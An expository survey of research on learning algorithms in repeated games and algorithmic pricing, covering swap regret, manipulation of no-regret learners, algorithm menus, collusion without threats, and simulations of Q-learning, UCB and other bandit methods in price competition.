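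Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, identify part of what is missing. If every player uses projected gradient ascent with full feedback and suitably decreasing steps, no player ends up with regret against two kinds of replacement:

- **Leaving a group.** Choose any group of actions that doesn't include all of them. Whenever the player took an action from the group, replace it with a random draw from the actions outside.
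- **Moving around a cycle.** Arrange some of the actions in a circle. Whenever the player took one of them, replace it with one of its two neighbours, each with probability 1/2.

A joint distribution that passes all these tests is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. If the group contains every action but one, leaving it means always playing the remaining action, so the tests include everything that external regret covers. They don't include every separate replacement that swap regret allows. The set of these equilibria therefore lies between the correlated and the coarse correlated equilibria.

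These tests are enough to rule out the 101-round schedule if the sellers can also charge, say, 993 and 990. If 1,000, 993 and 990 are placed in a circle, the replacement changes each 1,000 to 993 or 990 and leaves the rounds at 10 unchanged. A seller would then have earned about 991 instead of 500 in the expensive round, or 4.9 more per round over the cycle. Two sellers using projected gradient ascent therefore can't keep to this schedule in the long run, even though nobody designed the algorithm to have low swap regret.

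Ahunbay and Bichler also apply the idea to markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. If the curve of a single seller's profit against its price is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere, two sellers who share the lowest cost are enough to bring the price to within one step of cost. If the curve has straight stretches, the proof needs three such sellers.

The profit curve is straight, for example, in a market where every buyer is willing to pay up to the same amount. With just two sellers in that market, the outcome depends on how the available prices are spaced. Arbitrarily small changes to how the algorithm measures distances between mixed strategies are enough to restore convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria don't depend on such details, but gradient ascent does, because adding or duplicating an action changes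 the direction in which it moves.

Researchers are still developing these intermediate guarantees. Hartline and colleagues (2026) report that Cai and others have introduced proximal correlated equilibria, a more general framework for gradient-based learning that includes semicoarse equilibria as a special case. A seller's algorithm can therefore be safer than its stated guarantee implies, but how much safer depends on the update rule and sometimes on the price list.

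## What happens when one side learns and the other plans around it?

A seller who knows which algorithm a rival uses can predict how the rival will respond and plan around it. The rival is then called the learner, and the seller is the optimiser. The optimiser tries to get the highest total payoff over the game, even if that means having regret.

The optimiser's simplest plan is to play the same mixed strategy in every round. A no-regret learner eventually finds a best reply to it, so the optimiser can choose the mixture that earns it the most against the learner's best reply. This payoff is the game's Stackelberg value, which is never lower than the optimiser's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that under mild assumptions an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. *Is Learning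 in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that this can take exponentially many rounds against some no-regret algorithms.

### Changing course halfway

Against some learners, an optimiser can do much better by changing its play over time. Multiplicative weights, Exp3 and Follow the Perturbed Leader are all mean-based algorithms, which almost never play an action whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another. Their weakness is that old payoffs count as much as new ones. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with the optimiser's payoff first:

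| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

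Suppose the game lasts 100 million rounds, and the optimiser plays Top in the first half and Bottom in the second. By halfway, Left has a total of 500,000, Right has 0 and Middle has −50 million, so the learner is playing Left. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 500,000 rounds. Middle now gains 1 per round, but it started so far behind that it only catches up with Right at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 49.5 million rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each of them, which averages 0.99 per round over the whole game.

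The learner ends up with about 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more. But its swap regret is about 0.5 per round, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round when the learner played Right.

An optimiser cannot exploit a learner with low swap regret in this way. Let m be the optimiser's average mixture over the rounds in which the learner played Right. If Right is not a best reply to m, the learner has swap regret from those rounds, so they can make up only a small share of the game. If Right is a best reply to m, the optimiser's average payoff in those rounds is what it would have got by committing to m, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to every other action, so over a long game the optimiser can gain almost nothing beyond the best fixed commitment.

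In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse. For any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimiser can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value, although that game may give the optimiser many actions. Low external regret is enough to protect a learner with only two actions, because it then implies low swap regret. It is also enough when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

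An auctioneer who changes the auction over time can take everything that a bidder using a mean-based algorithm would have gained, according to a 2018 result cited in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024). Gradient ascent does better in one common setting, the repeated first-price auction. Hartline and colleagues report that a 2024 paper proves an optimiser cannot manipulate it there, even though it doesn't generally have low swap regret.

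### The menu of an algorithm

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider also describe everything an optimiser could do against an algorithm by defining the algorithm's menu. The menu is the set of joint distributions of play that an opponent can bring about against the algorithm in the long run, together with all mixtures of these. The opponent picks the distribution that gives it the highest payoff, but its payoffs don't affect what is on the menu.

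When every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint distribution has to satisfy every player's no-regret inequalities. The outcomes in a menu have to satisfy only the learner's. In the market with two sellers and 15 prices, a coarse correlated equilibrium must satisfy 30 inequalities, but only the no-regret seller's 15 restrict an optimiser playing against it. The optimiser can therefore choose an outcome that leaves the optimiser itself with a lot of regret.

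The paper works out some small menus for a game in which the opponent plays A or B and the learner plays P or Q. The last column adds an example of an opponent who earns 1 whenever the two play A and P, or B and Q.

| Learner's algorithm | What is on the menu | Most that this opponent can average |
|---|---|---|
| Always play Q | Any mixture of (A, Q) and (B, Q) | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin in every round | Any mixture of A and B, with P and Q equally likely against each | 1/2 |
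| Alternate between P and Q | Every distribution in which P has a total share of 1/2 | 1 |
| Play P until the opponent first plays A, then Q forever | Any mixture of (B, P), (A, Q) and (B, Q) | 1 |

The algorithm that tosses a coin and the one that alternates both play P half the time, but the alternating one has a much larger menu because the opponent can time its actions to match the pattern. The last algorithm reacts to the opponent, so (A, P) can occur only once, which doesn't affect the long-run shares.

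For every mixed strategy of the opponent, a menu must contain that strategy paired with some independent reply, because the opponent can play the same mixed strategy forever and the learner will reply in some way. A set containing only (A, P) cannot be a menu, since the opponent might always play B.

The paper proves that any set that passes the test is a menu, provided that it contains its own boundary and all mixtures of its members. The proof has two steps. The first uses the approachability theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956, which shows how a learner can keep play close to a target set:

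1. After each round, find the point in the target set nearest to the joint distribution of play so far.
2. Draw a flat boundary through that point, with the target set on one side and the current distribution on the other.
3. Choose a mixed action that puts the expected result of the next round on the target's side, whatever the opponent does.

Step 3 is always possible if the set passes the test. A learner who knew the opponent's next mixed strategy could choose a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set, and the minimax theorem then guarantees a mixed action that works without that knowledge. Each round pulls the average payoff back towards the set, and the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

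This shows that play stays near the set, but not that the opponent can reach every point in it. The second step shows that it can, using the schedule and fallback described earlier. The opponent uses its first few moves to signal which point it wants, and both players then follow a schedule that leads there.

### The menu that all no-swap-regret algorithms share

All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of every outcome in which the opponent commits to a mixed strategy and the learner plays a best reply, plus all mixtures of such outcomes. As in the argument about Right, this is because low swap regret makes each of the learner's actions a best reply to what the opponent did in the rounds where the learner played it.

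Every no-regret algorithm's menu contains all the outcomes on the no-swap-regret menu. If the opponent plays one mixed strategy forever, any no-regret learner ends up playing a best reply. If two replies are equally good, the opponent can change its mixture slightly to make the learner prefer one of them. This argument requires that the learner has no redundant actions, such as two identical ones.

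In the long run, then, an optimiser has the same options against Blum and Mansour's method as against the quite different methods from 2023, although the time it takes to reach them may differ. It also follows that no stronger kind of regret guarantee could shrink this menu of options further. Algorithms with only low external regret, by contrast, can have very different menus.

A small menu protects the learner from manipulation, but it can exclude outcomes that both sides would prefer. In the game with Top and Bottom, an optimiser facing a no-swap-regret learner gets 0, and the learner gets at most 0.01. Suppose the designer adds an outcome in which the players choose Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Right in 40%, and Bottom and Middle in 10%. The optimiser would average 0.6 and the learner 0.105. No fixed action would have earned the learner more than 0 against the same play by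 the optimiser, so the larger menu still belongs to a no-regret algorithm.

The learner has a swap regret of 0.4 per round under this arrangement, since Middle would have given it a payoff of 1 in every round in which it played Right. It still does better by not switching to Middle, because the optimiser would then have no reason to play Bottom so often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite contract problems in which both sides benefit when the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

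### Why multiplicative weights can be strictly improved on

Since the best menu depends on the opponent, the paper compares algorithms across all possible opponents, assuming that each opponent always picks its favourite item from the menu. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent and strictly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

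Every no-regret algorithm guarantees the learner the same minimum payoff, which is the most it can secure against an opponent who only wants to hurt it. The learner would be better off without any menu item that gives it only this minimum. If the designer removes such an item, an opponent who would have chosen it must choose another, and none gives the learner less. Removing an item that gives the learner more is riskier, because an opponent who wanted it might choose one that is worse for the learner.

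The designer can't remove the items on the no-swap-regret menu, since every no-regret algorithm has to offer them. For no-regret menus with finitely many corners, the paper proves that an algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu contains no floor-level items other than these unavoidable ones. All no-swap-regret algorithms meet this condition, and so do infinitely many others, which a designer can build by adding outcomes that leave no external regret and have payoffs above the floor, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.105.

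Multiplicative weights fails in some games. The paper's example, which comes from research on contracts, can be read as a worker choosing an effort level while an employer decides whether to pay a bonus. The table gives the worker's payoff.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full effort | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The floor is 0, because the worker can always make no effort and the employer can always withhold the bonus. Suppose the worker uses multiplicative weights and the employer pays the bonus slightly more than two-thirds of the time in the first half of the game. Full effort is then the best reply and earns the worker about 1/6 per round. In the second half the employer pays no bonus. The earlier bonuses still make some effort look worthwhile on average, so the worker keeps making it and loses 1/6 per round almost until the end.

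The worker averages 0, which is exactly the floor. No fixed level of effort would have earned more, but replacing "some effort" with "no effort" would have gained 1/12 per round, so this outcome isn't on the no-swap-regret menu. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the menu of multiplicative weights has finitely many corners in this game, so by the theorem a better algorithm exists. Its menu leaves out a floor-level item of this kind but keeps the other corners, so the better algorithm may also have high swap regret. The same holds for the Follow the Regularised Leader family, which includes multiplicative weights and a common form of gradient ascent.

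Pareto-optimality is a weak test on its own. An algorithm that always plays its part in the learner's favourite outcome also passes, though many opponents could exploit it. The algorithm does very well against an opponent who wants the same outcome, so no other algorithm beats it against every opponent.

### High prices without threats

These results have consequences for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a Bertrand market, where the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. Two sellers with no costs can charge any price from 1/k to 1 in steps of 1/k, where k is at least 20. Total demand is fixed, so the monopoly price is 1, while competitive prices are at most 2/k. The first seller to enter the market uses a no-regret algorithm. The second then looks for a strategy that does well against it.

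Even a very crude strategy is enough to raise prices. Suppose the second seller draws its price at random each round, with all prices equally likely. If the price steps are small, a learner charging p is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. The learner therefore settles at about 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. The random seller earns 1/8, and buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

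The paper proves that this happens with any no-regret learner, including one with low swap regret. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant share of the monopoly profit, however small the price steps are. The learner's share follows from the second seller's. If the second seller earns c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half the buyers in those rounds, so by its no-regret guarantee it must earn at least about c²/8.

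The constants in these proofs are tiny. The second seller's guaranteed profit is 6/625, or about 0.01. The paper's "near monopoly" prices come from numerical calculations of the best fixed price distribution for up to 200 price steps. In those calculations, each seller earns about 1/e of the monopoly profit, and the average price is about 2/e, or 0.74.

With very small price steps, one can derive these figures directly. Suppose the second seller wants the learner to earn v per round. It can charge at least x with probability v/x, for every x between v and 1. As in the Bertrand schedule described earlier, any price in that range below 1 then earns the learner v. A tiny extra probability near the top makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The second seller makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and its profit is

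∫ x × (v/x²) dx = v × ln(1/v), with x running from v to 1.

This is highest at v = 1/e, where it also equals 1/e. The second seller's prices then have the same distribution as in that schedule, but only one seller varies its price, and the sellers don't need a shared timetable.

| Second seller's strategy | Learner's price | Learner's profit | Second seller's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
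| All prices equally likely | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Best fixed distribution | just below 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Competitive pricing | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

In this market, the second seller couldn't earn more than 1/e against a mean-based learner, even by changing its strategy over time. Suppose the learner's best fixed price would have earned v. Then, for any price x, the second seller charged x or more in at most a fraction v/x of the rounds, so its average price was at most v + v × ln(1/v). Buyers never pay more than the second seller's price, so the sellers' combined profit can't exceed that average. The learner gets at least v of the profit, which leaves the second seller at most v × ln(1/v), and this is never more than 1/e.

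The best distribution may be hard to use in practice. With 100 price steps, the learner does nearly as well at any price from 0.36 to 0.98, and the second seller relies on the learner slightly preferring 0.98. In the paper, the share of rounds in which a learner doesn't play its best reply is at most its regret per round divided by the gap between its best and second-best actions. If regret is 0.003 and the gap is 0.001, this limit is 3, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 1. If the learner settled on 0.50 instead of 0.98, the second seller's profit would be only about 0.11. Making the preference for 0.98 stronger would speed up learning but reduce the second seller's profit somewhat.

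### An equilibrium between two algorithms

If the learner has low swap regret, the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which each seller's choice is an entire algorithm. The most either seller could gain per round by switching algorithms goes to zero as the game gets longer. Low swap regret limits the second seller to the Stackelberg value, so it can't do appreciably better than its best fixed distribution. The learner can't affect the second seller's prices and is already learning the best reply to them. This holds whichever seller enters first, and a similar equilibrium exists in every repeated game between two players.

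Neither seller's strategy contains a threat. The second seller never looks at the learner's prices, and the learner responds to the second seller's prices only to raise its own profit.

Still, the second seller has a reason not to undercut. Against a learner who always charges 0.98, a fixed price of 0.97 would have earned it 0.97 per round instead of about 0.36, so its external regret is about 0.6 per round. But if it actually charged 0.97 every round, the learner would lower its price and the profit would disappear. The learner's ordinary response therefore deters undercutting somewhat as a threat would, even though nobody designed it as one. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* claims only that the algorithms don't "explicitly encode" threats.

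High prices depend on the second seller accepting this regret. Both sellers earn much less in the construction by Maiti and colleagues described earlier, where the second seller has low external regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. The proof is of little practical use, because even with only 20 prices it applies only to games of more than 10^100 rounds, but simulations by Nisan and Zerah also suggest that prices become competitive.

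The main results also hold under logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences, though in both versions of the model buyers must buy from one of the sellers.

### Is this collusion?

Many economists use the word "collusion" only for schemes that reward high prices and punish low ones. On this view, if prices are high without such a scheme, some seller must be failing to maximise profit. "Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats" presents its equilibrium as a counterexample. Both sellers maximise profit and neither makes threats, yet prices are far above the competitive level. The paper suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to change.

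Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. By the standard of the single-round equilibrium, only the seller with the fixed distribution behaves non-competitively. The learner faces what looks like unchanging demand and learns to price well against it, as any good pricing algorithm should. Hartline adds that a workable definition of collusion must leave every seller some reasonable way to avoid colluding, and a learner in this position has no obvious alternative.

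*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* responds from the perspective of a regulator who wants to exclude high prices, whatever their cause. An audit of both sellers would catch the manipulating seller, because its swap regret doesn't go to zero. Some later work still uses the broader term. For example, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) lists the result among the explanations of algorithmic collusion and notes that sustained high prices are common to many definitions.

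The disagreement is mostly about the word, since both sides accept that one seller with low swap regret isn't enough to keep prices competitive. Hartline's argument seems like a good reason not to blame the learner on the evidence of its prices alone. But a seller might choose a learning algorithm because it expects a rival to exploit the algorithm, which would earn the seller 37% of the monopoly profit instead of almost nothing. Its prices would look exactly like those of an innocent seller. Hartline sees a similar difficulty with the other seller, because a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from someone who prices badly. The note concludes that regulation has to cover both.

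### Games with private information or several stages

In many real settings, a strategy is a plan that covers several situations. A seller might set one price for local buyers and another for visitors, and a poker player must decide how to play every possible hand. This makes swap regret harder to define. Suppose a seller charges each group the high price half the time. The seller might be alternating between "high for both" and "low for both", or between "high for locals only" and "high for visitors only". Each group's average price is the same in both cases, but replacing one plan with another would have different effects.

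Researchers have proposed several definitions. The stronger ones protect a learner from manipulation, but researchers suspect that no fast algorithm can achieve them. Fast algorithms exist for some of the weaker ones, which may not give the same protection. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a definition that avoids this trade-off.

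1. Summarise the game by its average joint profile, which contains just enough information to work out both players' average payoffs.
2. Write this profile as a mixture of pairs, in each of which the learner plays some strategy x and the opponent independently plays some strategy y. The pairs don't have to correspond to actual rounds.
3. For each pair, calculate how much the learner would gain by switching from x to a best reply to y, and average these gains using the weights in the mixture.
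4. Choose the mixture that makes this average as small as possible.

Profile swap regret is zero exactly when the profile is a mixture of cases in which the opponent commits to a strategy and the learner plays a best reply. The same description applies to the no-swap-regret menu in simpler games, and the main results carry over. An optimiser can gain no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if and only if the learner has low profile swap regret. All algorithms with this guarantee are Pareto-optimal and share one menu, which lies inside every no-regret menu.

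The paper also gives an efficient algorithm whose profile swap regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The algorithm uses Blackwell's method to steer play towards the shared menu. It keeps this regret low even though calculating the regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast way to do it in general.

The guarantee assumes the learner can see the opponent's strategy after each round. If the learner sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned, it needs a stricter form of swap regret to be safe from manipulation in every game.

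In simpler games, two no-swap-regret learners can reach exactly the outcomes that a mediator could arrange by giving each player private advice. In these richer games, however, two learners with low profile swap regret can reach some outcomes that no single mediator could arrange. For each player, some mediator could arrange the outcome with advice that player would want to follow, but there may be no single mediator whose advice both would want to follow.

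## Do ordinary learning algorithms coordinate without being designed to?

A no-regret guarantee permits the 101-round schedule, but a program would follow that schedule only if someone designed it to. Most sellers use standard methods from statistics and machine learning, some of which have no guarantee against arbitrary opponents. Whether two programs using these methods keep prices high depends on how each one learns.

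Nisan and Zerah simulated three standard learning algorithms in the market with two sellers and 15 prices. Multiplicative weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader, each playing a copy of itself for a million rounds with a learning rate of 0.005, settled at the competitive price, while Q-learning settled well above it.

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of the situation that follows. After each round, the program moves its estimate for the chosen action partway towards the value implied by that round's result. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

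Calvano and colleagues published experiments in 2020 that prompted much of the later research. In these experiments, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. Each seller chose among 15 prices, so it had 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. The two programs typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, so each seller earned about 0.30 per round, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. High prices also emerged when the sellers' costs or demand differed, when there were more than two sellers, and when the market was uncertain.

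### Giving up actions that almost always do worse

Nisan and Zerah attribute the competitive result to a property called domination-avoiding. An action a is δ-dominated up to round t if, for some other action a′, a earned at least as much as a′ in at most δt of the first t rounds. With δ = 0.01, for example, a earned less than a′ in at least 99% of those rounds. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for every opponent and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, in a long enough game, it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of the rounds.

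The purpose-built algorithm that follows the 101-round schedule doesn't have this property, since it keeps charging 1,000 although 993.1 would always have earned more.

The proof resembles the earlier argument about the highest price, but it covers any finite game where all the players are domination-avoiding:

1. Suppose action a pays less than a′ whatever the other players do. Then a has done worse in every round so far, so its player uses it in a share of rounds that goes to zero.
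2. Suppose another player's action b can match b′ only when someone plays a. Since a has become rare, b now does worse than b′ in almost every round, so it disappears too.
3. Each disappearance can expose further actions in the same way. There are finitely many actions, so the process ends, and only actions that survive it can keep a lasting share of play.

In the standard market, this process removes every price except those very close to the competitive one.

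Many algorithms are domination-avoiding, including all mean-based algorithms and fictitious play, which plays a best reply to the past frequencies of the other players' actions. All no-swap-regret algorithms are also domination-avoiding, although none of them can be mean-based.

Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate also has the domination-avoidance property without being mean-based. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, the first quarter of the game counts as much as the other three quarters together. Suppose A beats B by 1 in each round of the first quarter, and B beats A by 0.9 in each round after that. At the end, the algorithm still puts more weight on A, even though B is ahead by about 0.43 per round on average. A mean-based algorithm would have switched to B. Domination-avoidance doesn't require the switch, because A did better in a quarter of the rounds.

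The theorem describes only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity and gives no estimate of how long the process takes. It also assumes that payoffs depend only on the players' actions. When demand is random, a worse price sometimes earns more than a better one by luck, so it may never count as dominated.

Mean-based algorithms are less affected by luck because they compare average payoffs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Martin Bichler, Julius Durmann and Matthias Oberlechner, proves that these algorithms converge to prices at or next to a Nash equilibrium when sellers with equal costs face linear demand or when the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. The proof allows for random payoffs and for sellers who enter the market at different times. For logit demand, the paper has only numerical evidence, but Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers that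 case when payoffs have no noise.

### Learning that a price cut has consequences

Calvano and colleagues' version of Q-learning remembers the last round's prices, but memory alone does not explain the high prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that if a seller runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of the 225 situations, the combination is still domination-avoiding. They argue that prices rise because Q-learning also counts the value of the situation its action leads to.

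Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one of them cuts to 1.66, gaining about 0.07 in that round. If the cut leads to just one round at the competitive price, the seller loses about 0.11 in the next round. A seller that weights the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one is better off not cutting. A Q-learner can learn this by trial and error, because a cut leads to a situation with a low value. A domination-avoiding algorithm can't act on this, since it must give up any price that almost always earns less than another in the current round.

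This fits what Calvano and colleagues observed. Nobody had programmed their algorithms to punish price cuts, but after a cut they charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to high ones.

Later studies suggest that some of the high prices may come from poor learning rather than foresight. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reviews work by Xavier Lambin in which Q-learners with no memory of past prices also reach high prices, even though they cannot punish a price cut. It also cites a study in which high prices broke down when researchers moved trained programs to a market other than the one they had learned in.

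Q-learning has no guarantee against arbitrary opponents. It finds a best reply if the other players' strategies stay fixed, but an opponent who can predict its choices can exploit it. The opponent assigns a payoff of 0 to the action the Q-learner currently rates highest and 1 to the other, as it would against a deterministic rule. With two actions, no memory and 10% random exploration, the Q-learner earns an average of 0.05 per round, and its external regret is at least 0.45 per round.

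### Price experiments that line up

Sellers can also reach high prices when their programs neither look ahead nor observe each other's prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers who both use a method called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". Each seller treats its rival's influence on profits as random noise. In round t, the basic version of UCB gives every price that it has already tried n times a score of

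average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

and then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried, so the program keeps checking them, but less and less often.

The main simulations used linear demand. A seller who charged p against a rival's price r sold 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units and had no costs. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80, and each seller could choose any price from 0.10 to 1.00 in one-cent steps. Hansen and colleagues ran a refined version of UCB for two million rounds and analyzed the last thousand.

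Prices depended on how much random noise was added to each seller's profit. They ended near 0.40 when the noise could be as large as 10 in either direction, far more than a seller could earn in a round, and near 0.80 when it was at most 0.1. In the low-noise case, the two sellers' prices were also closely correlated. The same contrast appeared with logit demand and with another method that ranks prices by a score.

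A theorem for the extreme case with no noise and only two prices shows why. Suppose two sellers play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 0.6 if both set the high price and 0.2 if both set the low price.

1. UCB tries each price once in the first two rounds. The sellers may try them in the same order or in opposite orders, but either way both finish with identical records.
2. UCB makes no random choices except to break ties, so identical records lead to identical choices in round 3 and in every round after that.
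3. From then on, neither seller ever undercuts the other. Each sees that the high price earns 0.6 and the low price 0.2, and concludes that the high price is better.
4. The bonus makes them recheck the low price from time to time, but they do so together and see the same disappointing result.

If the sellers tried the prices in the same order, the formula makes them charge the low price only about 170 times in a million rounds. Each seller's data are accurate but misleading, because the rival's price changed every time its own did. Enough noise gives the sellers different records, so they experiment at different times and discover that undercutting is profitable.

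Hansen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how the sellers experimented. When both sellers chose a price at random in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit so far, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other immediately copied its price, prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level.

UCB's guarantee applies only when each price's profits are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover play against a rival who is also learning. It fails in the two-price game, where both sellers charge the high price almost all the time. Each would have earned more against the other's prices by always charging the low price, so external regret never goes to zero.

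In the linear market, sellers with a no-regret guarantee couldn't have kept prices high at all, for much the same reason as firms in a Cournot market. Write d₁ and d₂ for the amounts by which the two prices differ from 0.40. If neither seller would have gained by always charging 0.40, the average of

0.3(d₁² + d₂²) + 0.6(d₁ − d₂)²

must be zero or less. No term can be negative, so both prices must be 0.40 in essentially every round. At 0.80, by contrast, each UCB seller earns 0.192 per round and could have earned 0.256 by always charging 0.53.

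Hansen and colleagues also looked for signs of this pattern on Amazon, using earlier data on 830 best-selling products. For each product, they measured the correlation between the top two sellers' prices. These correlations clustered near zero and near one. Where demand appeared steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers charged significantly more relative to other sellers, and their prices tended to be more correlated. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because Hansen and colleagues didn't know which sellers used algorithms, what their costs were or how demand behaved.

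### Estimates that go out of date

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022), the sellers' prices become linked even though the sellers experiment independently and at random. The paper explains simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which Q-learners with no memory of past prices reached high prices. In a simplified version, two sellers can charge 0.50 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.50, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing.

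With occasional random experiments, play goes through a cycle:

1. Both sellers charge 2, and their estimates for that price are close to 1. A seller that tries 0.50 now and then earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.50 gradually rises above its estimate for 2.
2. That seller switches to 0.50. The other suddenly earns nothing at 2 and soon switches as well.
3. With both at 0.50, each earns only 0.625, and their estimates for that price fall quickly.
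4. The sellers rarely try 2 during this phase, so their estimates for it stay much as they were when both charged it. Before long 2 looks better again, and both return to it at nearly the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the estimates "spontaneous coupling". It doesn't involve punishment, and it doesn't require foresight, since the cycle also occurs when the programs optimize only for the current round.

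To find out when it happens, the paper analyses a continuous-time version of Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players have 2 dollars each and can put their money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets 3.60 when both invest and 2 when neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other invests gets 3.80. If both players start with the same estimates, lasting cooperation is possible only if they explore at random less often than

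1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 this threshold is about 67%. Researchers usually set exploration at 10% or less. With 10% exploration, the paper's formula implies that both players prefer to invest about 99% of the time, unless their initial estimates lead them to defect permanently. The threshold does not depend on how much weight the players give to the future. Simulations in which the players start with different estimates show similar but less regular cycles.

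Cooperation depends on unequal speeds of learning. A program that updates only the action it took learns quickly about the action it currently rates highest and slowly about the others. If it can work out what the other actions would have earned in the same round, it can update all its estimates at once. During a price war, a seller that does this keeps recording that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, so it never returns to that price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that with equal learning speeds, these programs find the dominant action if there is one. In games like the market with 15 prices, they keep only actions that survive successive elimination, if they explore only a little.

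This matches an earlier finding by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in a market where both sellers had costs of 2 and could choose from 100 prices up to 10. When the programs updated their estimates only for the price they charged, prices ended above the competitive level. When they updated their estimates for every price, prices ended at one of the two equilibria, about 2.03 and 2.13.

Even when Q-learning updates every estimate, it has no guarantee against arbitrary opponents, because an opponent can still predict the action it rates highest and make that action yield nothing. These programs therefore lack the no-regret guarantee, yet they compete. The algorithm built for the 101-round schedule has the guarantee and keeps prices high.

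The coupled Q-learners and the UCB sellers also show that Nisan and Zerah's explanation covers only some of the ways algorithms can fail to be domination-avoiding. In the two-price games, the low price would earn a seller more in every round. The sellers don't look ahead, but they still keep charging the high price because they never learn what the low price would have earned in the same rounds.

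An algorithm can avoid this mistake even if it sees only its own payoff. Exp3, for example, gives more weight to the results of rarely tried prices, so on average it learns about every price at the same speed.

### Different algorithms in the same market

Hansen and colleagues and Banchio and Mantegazza both studied sellers who used the same method. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* tests what happens when they don't. It pairs four methods with copies of themselves and with each other:

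- a refined version of UCB;
- a version of Exp3 with a fixed rate of exploration, which is not mean-based;
- ε-greedy, which charges the price with the best average so far except for occasional random experiments;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average profit for each price from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest draw.

Each pair played in five markets with 21 prices. The markets covered three kinds of demand, and the sellers differed in two of the markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner ran every combination ten times for 250,000 rounds.

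Among these pairings, only UCB against a copy of itself produced clearly supracompetitive prices, though the result varied a lot from run to run. UCB against ε-greedy ended slightly above the competitive level, and all the other pairs ended close to it. In separate tests with Q-learning, prices again stayed high only when every seller used it. With more than three sellers, UCB prices were much closer to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues had found that prices stayed high with more sellers. The two findings are compatible if prices remain above the competitive level but the gap shrinks as sellers are added.

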